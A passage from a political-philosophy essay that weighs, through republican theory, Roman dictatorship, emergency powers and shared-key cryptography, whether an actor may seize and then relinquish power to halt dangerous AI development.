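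By this standard, people may stop a developer who is about to impose a grave risk on everyone, but they may not keep unchecked power over all developers afterwards. If Yudkowsky is right, however, the danger lasts for as long as anyone else could build a lethal system, so someone has to keep the power to stop developers. A republican who accepts the constraint will insist that whoever first intervened should not hold that power alone.

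Many people who believe in moral constraints think that these constraints give way when enough is at stake. A constraint might forbid imposing a halt to prevent a moderately bad outcome but allow it to prevent extinction. This view avoids the charge of fanaticism, but somebody has to decide whether the risk is great enough, and that would most likely be the actor imposing the halt.

### Who does the sum

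In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people shouldn't judge their own cases, because self-love makes them partial to themselves and their friends. He thought government was the remedy, but he rejected absolute monarchy because a king is only a man, and one who answers to nobody still judges his own case, with far more power than anyone had before there was a government.

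The halting actor would be judging its own case in almost every line of the example. It would estimate how dangerous its competitors are, how oppressive its own power would feel to others, and how likely it is to give that power up. People tend to be especially optimistic about whether they will give up power. Suppose the actor sincerely puts its chance of returning the power at 80%. It then expects a total of 24 and goes ahead. If the real chance is 60%, the expected total is 33, and it should have done nothing.

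The problem gets worse if several developers could each carry out the act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Suppose the act would do more harm than good, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

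The actor can reasonably reply that its competitors are also judges in their own cases, since each has decided that the risk it imposes on everyone else is acceptable. If the actor holds back because it might be biased, it leaves the decision to people who are at least as biased and who profit from continuing. Locke's principle counts against both sides and doesn't determine which of them should prevail.

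It does favour whichever side is willing to let someone else judge. If the actor shows its evidence to outsiders who could refuse permission, and its competitors won't do the same, it has a better claim to act than they have to continue. If there is no time to ask anyone first, it can still submit to judgement afterwards, but an actor that avoids judgement both before and after acting cannot answer Locke's objection.

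### Must republicans accept a benevolent despot?

Critics have long suspected that Pettit's theory would permit a benevolent despot. Brennan and Lomasky raised this objection to his early account of arbitrary power, arguing that a wise dictator could track people's interests without giving anyone a say. McBride points out that even the early account required something to force the ruler to track those interests, so the despot dominates his subjects however well he rules.

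This reply means the despot does not count as harmless, but he could still be better than the alternatives under a theory that only requires people to promote non-domination. If the risk of total domination in the example were above about 56%, the expected total without the act would be more than 60. Under such a theory, the act would then be the right choice even if the actor were certain never to return its power, although the actor would still count as a dominator.

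Pettit can resist this, but doing so somewhat weakens his view that non-domination is a goal. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he rejects any proposal about justice or democracy that breaks a principle of equal standing, on which "no one is special". McBride notes that this principle works as an absolute constraint, much like those in the Kantian theories that Pettit thinks too utopian. An actor that alone decides who may build AI, for as long as it likes, claims a special standing that the principle rules out.

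Pettit applies the principle to laws and institutions that people are meant to live under, so it can condemn the halting actor as a permanent institution without condemning a rescue. If it ruled out every unequal power, it would also rule out halting when the alternative was certain death for everyone, which is hard to believe. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient takes control of her body without asking, but nobody would consider him her superior unless he went on making her medical decisions after she woke up.

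Republicans who treat non-domination as a goal and those who treat it as a limit therefore agree about more than it first seems. Both can accept that someone may have to stop a catastrophe without permission, and both have a strong complaint if the rescuer then keeps broad, unchecked power. Both also have reason to ask anyone planning the act what they will do beforehand to make their power hard to keep. In the example, the actor can take such steps before the decisive act to raise the chance that it will return the power. If it could do so but chooses not to, that choice is evidence about what it will do in ten years.

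## Emergency power with an end date

The Roman republic dealt with a version of this problem for three centuries. To prevent the return of kings, the Romans gave the highest office to two consuls, who served for a year and could veto each other. This made it harder for one man to become everyone's master, but the consuls could be too slow to agree when an army invaded. In a crisis, the Romans therefore appointed a dictator, a title that was not yet pejorative. They gave him sweeping powers and expected him to give them up once he had finished his task.

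### How Rome appointed a dictator

Rome had no written constitution, so historians have to infer the rules from what the Romans did. Devereaux (2022), in *The Roman Dictatorship*, describes the usual procedure between 501 and 202 BC, when there were about 85 dictatorships:

1. The Senate, a council of former officials, advised the consuls to appoint a dictator. They could refuse but almost never did.
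2. One of the consuls named the dictator. He could choose anyone except himself, and if the consuls disagreed, they drew lots to decide who would choose.
3. An assembly of citizens may have confirmed the dictator's right to command, though historians know of no case in which it refused.
4. The appointment specified a task. This was usually a war, but some dictators only had to hold an election or hammer a ceremonial nail into the wall of a temple.
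5. The dictator chose a deputy, whose office ended with his own.
6. The consuls and other officials stayed in office under him. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens and could block official acts, remained outside his control.
7. The dictator stepped down when he had completed the task, or after six months if that came first.

The most famous dictator, Cincinnatus, stepped down after fifteen days in 458 BC. Devereaux says only the speed was exceptional, since a politician gained more by solving the crisis and leaving early than by serving the full term.

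Other people also held dictators to their tasks. In 363 BC, a dictator appointed to hammer in the nail began raising an army instead. He had to resign and faced prosecution the following year.

According to Devereaux, no dictator in this period tried to seize the state, because none had the means. A dictator could not make laws without an assembly, and the other officials had no reason to obey him if he stayed past his term. His soldiers were citizens serving for a short time, so he would have had to persuade voters to give up their own votes.

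This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it comes from Livy, who wrote centuries later and wanted to give his readers examples of good and bad character. Even if every case is accurate, a 3% risk of a coup in each term would still leave about a one in thirteen chance of 85 terms in a row without a coup. A halting actor would have only one term, which might be very long.

The rules were also looser than the list suggests. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, traces the tidy account of them largely to the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, who wanted to present Roman practice as a complete legal system. Six of the 94 recorded dictators stayed in office well beyond six months, and no surviving source reports that anyone objected. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar identified seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government.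 Van den Berge thinks informal restraints probably mattered more than legal ones. Romans expected a dictator to stay in office no longer than necessary and to keep *fides*, or good faith, which was a religious and moral duty as well as a legal one.

This is awkward for republicans, who don't want anyone's freedom to depend on a ruler's conscience. But a dictator who broke the custom also faced senators, tribunes and voters who shared it and could punish him. A halting actor would be the first of its kind, so nobody would have had centuries to learn what to expect from it or when to resist it.

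### Power that people give and power that someone takes

Machiavelli gives the best-known republican defence of the Roman dictatorship in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*. Some writers had blamed the office for Rome's later tyrants, who used the title of dictator. Machiavelli answers that the tyrants would have found another title if this one had not existed, since "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". In his view, Rome lost its freedom because citizens took authority for themselves after commanding armies for too long.

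Machiavelli argues that a dictator appointed by the public procedure was safe. A man needs great wealth and many followers to seize power, and free voters don't choose someone so formidable. The dictator also served for a limited time and for one purpose. He could act without consulting anyone and punish people without appeal, but he could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. Machiavelli adds that the Romans were not yet corrupt, so his argument depends partly on the character of the citizens.

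He also thinks every republic needs such an office. Ordinary government is slow because officials need one another's agreement. In an urgent danger, a republic without a lawful emergency power must either keep its rules and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them may do good the first time, but people learn that rules can be broken for a good cause, and later someone will use the same excuse for a bad one.

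Even if taking control by force succeeds, it sets a precedent that the next group wanting to do the same can cite. Leaving the world with no lawful way to stop a dangerous AI project is also risky, because somebody may then have to choose between catastrophe and breaking the rules.

But public approval is not enough. The next chapter of Machiavelli's *Discourses* is about the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans freely chose to write new laws and who became tyrants. Machiavelli blames this on their holding power for too long (a year or more) with no consuls or tribunes left to watch them. *Machiavelli Against Sovereignty*, an article on the decemvirs, remarks that recent studies of emergency power often start with his chapter on the dictator and overlook this one. The decemvirs are the more useful warning here. Even if everyone on Earth voted for a halting actor, they would be in the same position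 as the Romans under the decemvirs if nobody could oppose it afterwards.

### What Sulla and Caesar changed

After 202 BC, the Romans appointed no dictators for about 120 years. Then Sulla, a general who had won a civil war, revived the title in 82 BC while his soldiers were killing thousands of his opponents. Julius Caesar followed his example in 49 BC. Devereaux regards theirs as a new office with an old name:

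| | Earlier dictators | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose him | Usually a consul, on the Senate's advice | An assembly that his army had terrified | An official proposed a law to appoint him |
| Task | One stated problem | Reforming the constitution | Eventually the same as Sulla's |
| Term | Until the task was done, usually under six months | No limit | Repeatedly renewed, then for life |
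| Power to make laws | Only through an assembly | By decree | By decree |
| Tribunes | Outside his control | Unable to block him | Threatened with violence |

Sulla eventually resigned and retired from public life. But while he held power, no Roman was safe from him, and his resignation didn't undo the precedent. Caesar kept having his term renewed, and nobody was in a position to refuse, so the renewals didn't check his power even though they made it look as if others controlled his term. A month after he became dictator for life, a group of senators killed him.

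### Three conditions for a halting actor

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that no government can survive if it "excludes dictatorship when the life of the nation is at stake". He started from Rome, studied how modern democracies had governed in crises, and drew up eleven rules for keeping emergency power under control. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, in *The Law of the Exception* (2004), emphasise that such power is meant to be conservative, in that its purpose is to restore the ordinary constitution. Three conditions follow from this tradition, although the last is stricter than Roman practice:

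- Someone other than the holder declares the emergency.
- The holder cannot alter the constitution.
- The power lapses unless others renew it.

A halting actor fails the first condition if it decides for itself that AI has become dangerous enough to justify the decisive act. *Crisis Government*, an encyclopedia article, notes that people often want the executive to declare emergencies because this is more efficient, but it recommends reserving the decision for a body that gains no power from it.

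Lack of time would be a weak excuse for not asking, since even Yudkowsky's estimate gives the actor about two years, and a Roman consul could name a dictator overnight. A better excuse is that a public request would warn the actor's competitors, and that the world has no equivalent of the Roman Senate to ask. Governments could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on who would hear the evidence in private and what that evidence would have to show.

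The people who heard the request would also have to be independent. After the consul Claudius Pulcher bungled a battle in 249 BC, the Senate told him to appoint a dictator. He was so angry that he named his own former slave, who had to resign. Pulcher had followed the rule against naming himself, but only in form. An actor that asked a council of its own former employees for permission would be doing much the same.

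The second condition has to be adapted, because the world has no single constitution. The nearest equivalent is the set of rules about what the actor may stop, how long it keeps its power and who can remove it. An actor bound only by its own promises can rewrite all of these rules.

The actor could also change the world permanently without rewriting anything. One of Rossiter's rules is that emergency measures should not be permanent in character or effect. If the actor destroys its competitors' chips and their engineers find other careers, there may be no AI industry left to restore. It could instead store the chips and seal the research, but somebody might steal them and restart a dangerous project. An actor that wants its decisive act to be reversible has to accept some of this risk.

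The third condition concerns what happens to emergency power if nobody acts. Under American law, a president can declare a national emergency and renew it every year. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than forty years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as Donald Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. In South Africa, a state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority, and later ones need 60%. So a South African president needs more support to keep emergency powers as time passes, whereas an American president only has to keep Congress from overriding his veto.

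### A danger that does not end

Rome's rule that a dictator should stay no longer than necessary worked partly because everyone could see when an enemy army had gone home. The danger from AI has no such visible end. People can't unlearn an algorithm, and if chips keep improving, a dangerous system will be easier to build in twenty years than it is today. The danger might end if someone found a reliable defence against unsafe systems, or a way to build AGI that was safe and cheaper than any unsafe method. But nobody can predict when either will happen, and the actor may be the only one with enough information to judge whether it has. So even an honest actor who promised to hold power only as long as necessary could end up holding it forever.

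The Romans had trouble with long emergencies too. As their empire grew, their wars moved overseas and lasted for years, so a short dictatorship was of little use. Instead, they gave governors distant commands, often for long periods. Sulla had led the same army for more than five years by the time he took Rome in 82 BC, and Caesar commanded his in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. Both armies had become loyal enough to their generals to fight the republic. A halting actor is closer to these generals than to Cincinnatus, because its job has no obvious end and would make it stronger over time.

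An AI system that enforced the halt could make this worse. Caesar had to spend years winning his soldiers' loyalty, but the system might obey the actor's leaders from the first day.

A short fixed term would limit this growth, but it could end while the danger was still serious. Renewal by others is more flexible, though it can fail for bad reasons. Suppose others must vote each year to renew the actor's power, and each vote has a 2% chance of failing through deadlock even though the danger remains. The chance of at least one such failure in 30 years is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, which is a terrible risk if a single unsafe AGI could kill everyone.

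The solution is to separate the halt from the actor that enforces it. If a vote fails, the actor should lose its power, but the limits on dangerous AI should stay in force for a while under someone else. This is possible only if someone else can take over.

### Someone to take the power back

When a Roman dictator resigned, the consuls were still in office and knew how to govern, so he only had to stop giving orders. The halting actor can't return its power like this, because nobody had the power to stop every AI project in the world before it did. If it just gave up that power, the race it set out to end would resume. It has to transfer the power instead, for example to an international agency.

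Before the handover, the recipient would need its own inspectors and engineers, access to the actor's equipment and records, and legal authority that governments respected. If 5% of the outside engineers who could do this work left the field each year and nobody trained replacements, about 60% would remain after ten years and 21% after thirty. An actor that sincerely promised to leave in thirty years could then honestly conclude that nobody was able to replace it.

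The actor would have to lose the power as well as share it. A company that hands over software may keep a copy, unlike a general who gives up his army. Outsiders would need to be able to confirm that no copy remained, or at least to control the chips and electricity needed to run one. Otherwise the actor could take the power back whenever it disliked what the recipient was doing.

### Which arrangements help people in the meantime

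An actor could agree to a fixed end date, to regular renewal by others, or to hand over its power once stated conditions held. These conditions might be that an agency can detect any large training run and has passed several tests of its ability to stop one. The three arrangements do different things for people who have to live through the emergency:

| | Does it shorten the emergency? | Does it reduce domination during the emergency? |
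|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Yes, if someone can enforce it | Hardly, unless others can punish abuses afterwards |
| Renewal by others | Yes, if they are able to refuse | Partly, because the actor has to keep their approval |
| Handover on stated conditions | Only if someone else judges whether the conditions hold | No, unless the actor hands over some powers early |

A fixed end date protects the schoolteacher in Lagos least before it arrives. Pettit holds that even brief power can dominate, and an actor with a ten-year term could lock her account at any time during it. The date would restrain the actor sooner if its leaders knew they would face a court afterwards. Some Roman dictators could expect a trial, but Sulla had a law passed that gave him immunity.

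Making a handover depend on conditions suits a danger with no natural end, but the conditions are easy to manipulate. An actor that judges the agency's readiness itself can always ask for one more test. Even with an outside judge, the actor keeps all its power until the final day unless the handover happens in stages. It could first give up the power to decide which projects are dangerous, then the power to inspect them, and finally the means of stopping them. The first stage alone would help the schoolteacher, because the actor could no longer invent a reason to stop any project it chose.

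Shortening the emergency can matter less than reducing the actor's domination during it. In the invented example where the decisive act reduced total domination only if the chance of return was above 71%, cutting the emergency from ten years to one would lower that threshold only to about 65%. Keeping the ten years but halving the actor's domination score while it held power would lower the threshold to about 11%. Halving the score makes more difference because it also protects people if the actor never leaves.

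Renewal by others can help in both ways, but only if those others have good information, don't depend on the actor's AI and have a replacement ready. Even then, the actor needs their approval only when they vote. If they vote every six months, the actor could close the schoolteacher's account the day after a vote, and by the next one they might have a hundred larger matters to discuss. To protect her between votes, someone would need the power to stop or reverse a single decision.

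## Shared keys and vetoes

Someone could protect the schoolteacher in Lagos between votes by building the halting actor's system so that it carries out no order until other people approve. With this change, the halting actor becomes the checked actor. How well the change protects her depends on how many people must approve, who they are and what happens when they can't agree.

### Locking the system

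A k-of-n rule gives keys to n holders and lets an order take effect only if at least k of them approve it. Under a four-of-seven rule, any four of the seven holders are enough.

An actor that only promises to follow such a rule can break its promise. To bind itself, it has to make its system unable to act without the keys. The cryptographer Adi Shamir worked out the mathematical part in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

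Shamir's method needs only one short number per person. In the simplest case, any two holders can open the lock:

1. Suppose the secret code is 5. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret.
2. Each holder receives one point on the line, such as (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14).
3. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 5.
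4. A single holder can't, because lines through her point cross the axis everywhere.

A four-of-seven rule uses a curve that four points determine, f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³, where s is the secret and the computer picks a₁, a₂ and a₃ at random. The computer replaces every result with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that three holders together can't even narrow down the secret.

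But whoever sets up the secret may keep a copy, and once four holders have combined their parts, anyone who sees the whole secret can use it again without asking them. Newer methods avoid this by letting each holder add part of a digital signature to one particular order, so the whole key never exists in one place. Cryptography doesn't help if the actor also owns machines that work without a signature, so outsiders have to inspect the machines as well as hold the keys.

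### How many keys?

Requiring more keys makes abuse harder, but it also makes it harder to act when the danger is real. Suppose, using invented figures, that seven holders decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive order, because he is corrupt, careless or deceived by the actor, and a 20% chance of refusing a needed one.

Under a four-of-seven rule, an abusive order succeeds if four, five, six or seven holders approve it. The chance that exactly four do is 35 × 0.1^4 × 0.9^3, or about 0.26%, since there are 35 ways to choose four people from seven. The larger groups bring the total to 0.27%. The same method gives the other figures:

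| Keys required | Abusive orders that succeed | Needed orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 42% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 79% |

Requiring only one of seven keys is worse than trusting a single holder, who would approve just 10% of abusive orders. Requiring all seven almost eliminates abuse, but most needed orders then fail, and one lost key would disable the system. Four looks like a sensible compromise, unless the failure of a single needed order could kill everyone. In that case three might be better, even though it lets through about nine times as much abuse.

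The table's figures depend heavily on the holders' independence. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone captures all the holders at once. A powerful state might threaten them, or they might all rely on the actor's own AI to assess the actor's evidence. The chance of abuse under the four-key rule then rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0027, or about 5.3%. Requiring all seven keys would lower this only to 5.0%, and 79% of needed orders would still fail.

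The actor can also ask more than once. If the holders considered each request without regard to earlier ones, an actor that submitted a hundred abusive orders would have a 24% chance of getting at least one approved. Real holders would probably grow suspicious, but less quickly if every order looked different and came with a plausible reason.

The rule also cannot make up for bad holders. If each independently had a 60% chance of approving an abusive order, at least four of the seven would approve it 71% of the time, which is worse than the 60% chance if one of them decided alone.

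### What happens when they can't agree

When every key is necessary, each holder has a veto. The effect of a veto depends on what happens by default if someone uses it:

| What the holder can veto | What happens after a veto | Who may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a project | The project continues | Everyone, if it is dangerous |
| Permitting a project | The project never starts | Its developers, and anyone it would have helped |
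| Changing the rules | The old rules stay | Anyone the old rules treat badly |

If every large AI project needed four of the seven keys to start, and the holders made mistakes at the same rates, only 0.27% of dangerous projects would get permission. Requiring four keys to stop a project would leave 3.3% of dangerous ones running. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe should therefore prefer permits. But permits give the holders power over every developer, including those nobody suspects of anything. If each holder could veto a permit, a government with a key could keep a rival country's hospitals from ever getting a new diagnostic system.

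A veto over rule changes protects people from an actor that wants to rewrite its own limits. It also lets one holder keep an outdated limit in force for the whole world, and a holder whose companies profit from it has good reason to do that.

Different decisions can require different numbers of keys. For example, two might be enough to halt a project for three days, four to keep it closed and six to change the limits. Almost every needed halt would then happen in time. About 15% of attempts at an abusive halt would also succeed, but these halts would end after three days as long as the same two holders couldn't order another.

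The keys also have to cover everything the actor can do. If they control only the switch that stops large training runs, the actor can still lock the schoolteacher's account without asking anyone.

### The bomb and the Security Council

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and would inspect and license the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Baruch wanted a fast response to violations because "the bomb does not wait upon debate," so he insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment.

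Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. He also refused to weaken the veto. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that the Soviet people could not count on the benevolence of the majority that would run the control agency. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

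Gromyko served a dictatorship and had obvious reasons to want a delay, but republicans should recognise his objection to depending on other people's goodwill. Baruch was also right that a country that can veto its own punishment has little reason to keep its word. A four-of-seven rule would deny the offender a veto, but it would not have satisfied Gromyko if America's friends held four of the keys. Another weakness of Baruch's timetable was that it would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked and given it a large say in whether they did.

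The Security Council still works by the rule Gromyko defended. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision now needs nine of the fifteen members' votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. If each of the five independently had a 20% chance of blocking a needed decision, 67% of such decisions would be blocked. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by eleven members, that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. The United States has vetoed several resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. Under Article 108, any permanent member can also block an amendment to the Charter, including one that would take away its veto. The other 188 UN members have no veto to protect them from the Council's decisions.

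The American armed forces use shared keys for nuclear weapons. Their two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon, and each of the two must be able to notice if the other does something unauthorised. In an underground launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. But the officers check only whether a launch order is authentic. The president can give the order without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

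The officers' keys therefore protect against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. If a halting actor gave seven employees keys and trained them to check signatures, it could claim to have shared its power, but its leaders would still control the system.

### Who would hold the keys to AI?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban some kinds of research. The two countries don't trust each other, so much of the proposal is about how each could verify what the other was doing. Their mutual suspicion makes either less likely to help the other abuse the system. It protects third countries less well, since the two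 could agree on limits that suited them both.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a much rougher veto in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Each strong state would in effect hold a key it could use alone. The table suggests that a one-key rule invites abuse, although a state that risks war by using its key will be more careful than one that only has to vote.

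In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* calling for a ban on developing it. The ban would last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. This resembles a lock with two keys, one for the public and one for scientists, but the signatories didn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

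Amodei's plans would give outsiders fewer keys, because his embedded evaluators could not refuse permission and a regulator could refuse it only in its own country.

### A mixed constitution

Republicans have long wanted a mixed constitution, which divides power among different kinds of institutions. The Greek historian Polybius, writing in the second century BC, thought it explained Rome's success. A consul commanded the army but needed the Senate to send food and pay. The Senate couldn't pass a decree if a tribune objected, and treaties needed the approval of the people. According to Liggett (2013), Pettit values mixed government only as a means of promoting non-domination. He would therefore judge a division of power by whether it leaves people less at anyone's mercy.

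A mixed constitution would give different powers to different groups instead of giving identical keys to seven similar governments. An assembly of states might set the limits, a court might decide whether a project had exceeded them, and engineers employed by neither might control the machines. Anyone trying to capture the whole system would have to corrupt people with different jobs, employers and loyalties. If this lowered the chance of joint capture from 5% to 1%, the chance of abuse under the four-key rule would fall from 5.3% to 1.3%, a reduction that adding keys could not achieve.

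But dividing power can conflict with other things republicans want. Ronzoni (2017), in *Republicanism and Global Institutions*, lists three aims for such institutions:

- They should avoid concentrating too much power.
- They should bring informal, unequal power under institutional control.
- They should encourage active and vigilant citizens.

These aims can conflict in the choice of a halting actor. Seven independent keyholders would avoid a concentration of power, but if they often blocked needed orders, AI companies would keep their informal power to endanger everyone. An agency strong enough to control those companies would be a new concentration of power. Citizens can more easily watch a government they know than a distant panel, but a national government may be too weak to restrain a foreign company.

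Ronzoni notes that republicans have disagreed before about the size of states. Rousseau favoured small ones in which citizens could really govern themselves, while Madison favoured large, diverse ones in which no faction could easily dominate the rest. Ronzoni concludes that the ideal of non-domination doesn't by itself settle whether to keep a world of states or replace it with a cosmopolitan order. The three aims have to be balanced, although one may take priority at a particular time. A defender of the halting actor would say that an approaching catastrophe is such a time.

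Ronzoni also sees a modest case for changing global institutions step by step, because people can reverse a small experiment that goes wrong. The decisive act can't be tried on a small scale, since it changes the whole world in a day. With shared keys, two countries could start by sharing control of a few data centres and find out how often needed orders failed before anyone relied on the arrangement to prevent a catastrophe.

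### The people who can stop the actor could also help it

Even if the four-of-seven rule works as intended, the actor can still do whatever it likes when four holders agree. There are 35 possible groups of four, so the schoolteacher might reasonably wonder whether the rule has freed her or replaced one master with 35.

The worry applies to more than shared keys. Dowding (2011) points out in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* that whatever a person wants to do, some group of other people could stop her by acting together. If that possibility is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated.

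Simpson uses this to argue that republican freedom is impossible. On Pettit's theory, the state protects people from one another, and the people protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it, if necessary by revolution. If the people are too weak to overthrow a government, the state dominates everyone. But if they are strong enough to do so, they are also strong enough to crush any individual, and so they dominate each of their own members.

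One could answer that no single citizen has this power. Kolodny suggested a test that supports this answer, which is whether the interference would happen if one person wanted it and everyone else's wishes stayed as they are. If none of the other keyholders wants to harm the schoolteacher, no keyholder passes the test, so none of them dominates her. Simpson replies that the test misses powers that people have only together. For example, a president, a defence minister and a military chief might be able to launch a nuclear strike only by turning three keys at exactly the same moment. The three can launch it together, though none can alone. Simpson therefore adds a second test, which is whether the interference would happen if all the members of a group wanted to interfere together. By that test, the actor and any four keyholders together dominate the schoolteacher, however decent they all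 are.

An equal vote among the holders wouldn't help much either. In Simpson's example, a gang attacks one of its own members. The victim may have had as much influence over the gang as any other member, but he doesn't control what the others are doing to him. A Nigerian keyholder outvoted by the others would be in a similar position.

### When a crowd has power

Christian List and Pettit tried to avoid the coalition problem by counting a group as a threat only if it is a group agent, such as a corporation. On this view, a class of students who could together drive their professor out of the room doesn't count, because they have no shared plan to do so. Simpson objects that protesters who restrain a government are often no more organised than the students. Republicans can't rely on loosely organised crowds to protect people and then ignore the same crowds when they might be a threat.

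Lovett's answer is the idea of a latent team, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a group that has already solved the problem of acting together, or is about to. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the idea precise with a game. Two strangers can stop a traveller from passing through town, but only if both turn up. Suppose that turning up costs each of them 3 and that stopping her is worth 5 to each. One stranger's result depends on what the other does:

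| | The other turns up | The other stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| He turns up | 5 − 3 = 2 | −3 |
| He stays at home | 0 | 0 |

Each should turn up only if he expects the other to. If each expects the other to stay at home, both do, and the traveller passes safely. This remains true even if stopping her is worth 500 to each of them, because neither can do it alone. Ingham and Lovett conclude that in this situation the strangers don't have the power to stop her, so they are a "mere multitude" and dominate nobody. Larger crowds usually find it even harder to act, because people don't know what the others want and each hopes that someone else will take the risk.

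Elections, petitions and a tradition of protest give citizens of a well-run republic more reason to expect that others will join them in resisting an official who abuses his power. So they can control their government even though not every crowd in a restaurant dominates the customers.

Simpson thinks people in rich, stable countries underestimate how easily crowds turn violent. Ingham and Lovett can accept that this is true of some places. Where everyone knows that others will join an attack, the crowd is a team and does dominate its likely victims. Their reply still succeeds because it only has to show that not every crowd is like this.

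But unlike the strangers, the keyholders have a meeting room, a ballot and a rule for counting approvals, and a holder who approves an order loses almost nothing if the others refuse. In the game, this is like cutting the penalty for turning up from 3 to nearly 0. The k-of-n rule exists to help the keyholders act together, so the reply that clears an ordinary crowd of domination implies that the panel does dominate.

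### Constraining the keyholders

The charge might not apply to the keyholders if something constrained them well enough. Ingham and Lovett don't require protection from every conceivable motive, since someone might be willing to go to prison just to keep a friend from leaving the house. They say we can ignore such motives if nothing would change once it was common knowledge that the powerful person lacked them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

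They apply this to a wife whose husband has the legal right to forbid her to work. She is certain he never would, but employers aren't, so they don't try to recruit her, and she sees little point in training for a job. If everyone knew he would never object, they would all behave differently. People therefore can't ignore the danger, and he dominates her even though she trusts him completely.

The schoolteacher might trust all seven keyholders in the same way. But if a bank in Lagos refused to lend to her school because the panel could cut off its AI system, their power would still shape her life. Examining the holders one by one also isn't enough. Ingham and Lovett imagine an employee who keeps her job only if every member of a group votes for her. She might have no reason to worry about any particular member, but good reason to worry that at least one will vote against her. The same is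 true of developers who need a unanimous permit.

A court could punish holders who approve abuse, which would restore some of the deterrent that protected the traveller. But this might also frighten honest holders into refusing needed orders. If their chance of refusing one rose from 20% to 30%, the share of needed orders that failed under the four-key rule would rise from 3.3% to about 13%.

The judges would then have power over the keyholders, and someone would have to check the judges. Ingham and Lovett leave the last check to citizens who are ready to enforce it, but they admit that popular control moves discretion without removing it, since either the people or legislators must decide questions such as whether gambling should be legal.

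One response they mention is to accept that any public discretion involves some domination, and ask how much there should be, over what, and in whose hands. That seems right for the halting actor. Shared keys can make abuse far less likely and limit what any one person can do, even though they don't end the actor's domination in the strict sense. Simpson's argument defeats the claim that a panel would leave everyone completely free, but it is no reason to prefer one unchecked actor to seven people who would have to conspire to abuse their power.

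### People who hold no key

Almost everyone would be without a key, so it matters a great deal who gets the seven. If they went to the seven most populous countries, Nigeria would have one, and the countries' governments would rule about half of humanity. But Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, with only about 12% of the world's people, could approve an order together. If the keys went to the countries that lead in AI and chips, Nigeria would have none.

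Even if Nigeria held a key, the schoolteacher would be one of more than 200 million people with a claim on how her government used it. The government might trade its approval for a loan, or give in to a stronger country. Pettit wants everyone to belong to a self-governing people that no other state or global body dominates. Giving a key to a government that depends on the other keyholders doesn't meet that standard.

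Her most reliable protection is still a narrow system, because even seven corrupt key holders can't lock her account with a switch that only halts very large training runs. A broader system would require her to trust people she didn't choose, and she would be safer if some of them could lose their positions for mistreating people who can't vote in the holders' countries. Lovett and Pettit point out that citizens control a democracy both through its ordinary procedures and through the prospect that they will resist if it disregards them. The world's population has no such procedures and little practice in resisting together, so for now it is closer to a collection of individuals than to a group that can act together.

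Any four holders can also refuse an abusive order, but only if they notice that it is abusive. An order that closes ten thousand accounts may look to them like a routine security measure. The schoolteacher would know that she had done no harm with hers, but unless she could make someone hear her appeal, none of the seven holders would find out.

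## Contesting the actor's decisions

An appeal would let the schoolteacher in Lagos start proceedings herself, which she can't do with a key her government holds. Pettit thinks power is compatible with freedom when the people subject to it can effectively challenge it. If he is right, an actor that could lose cases in a court it doesn't control might stop dominating people while keeping its power to halt AI development.

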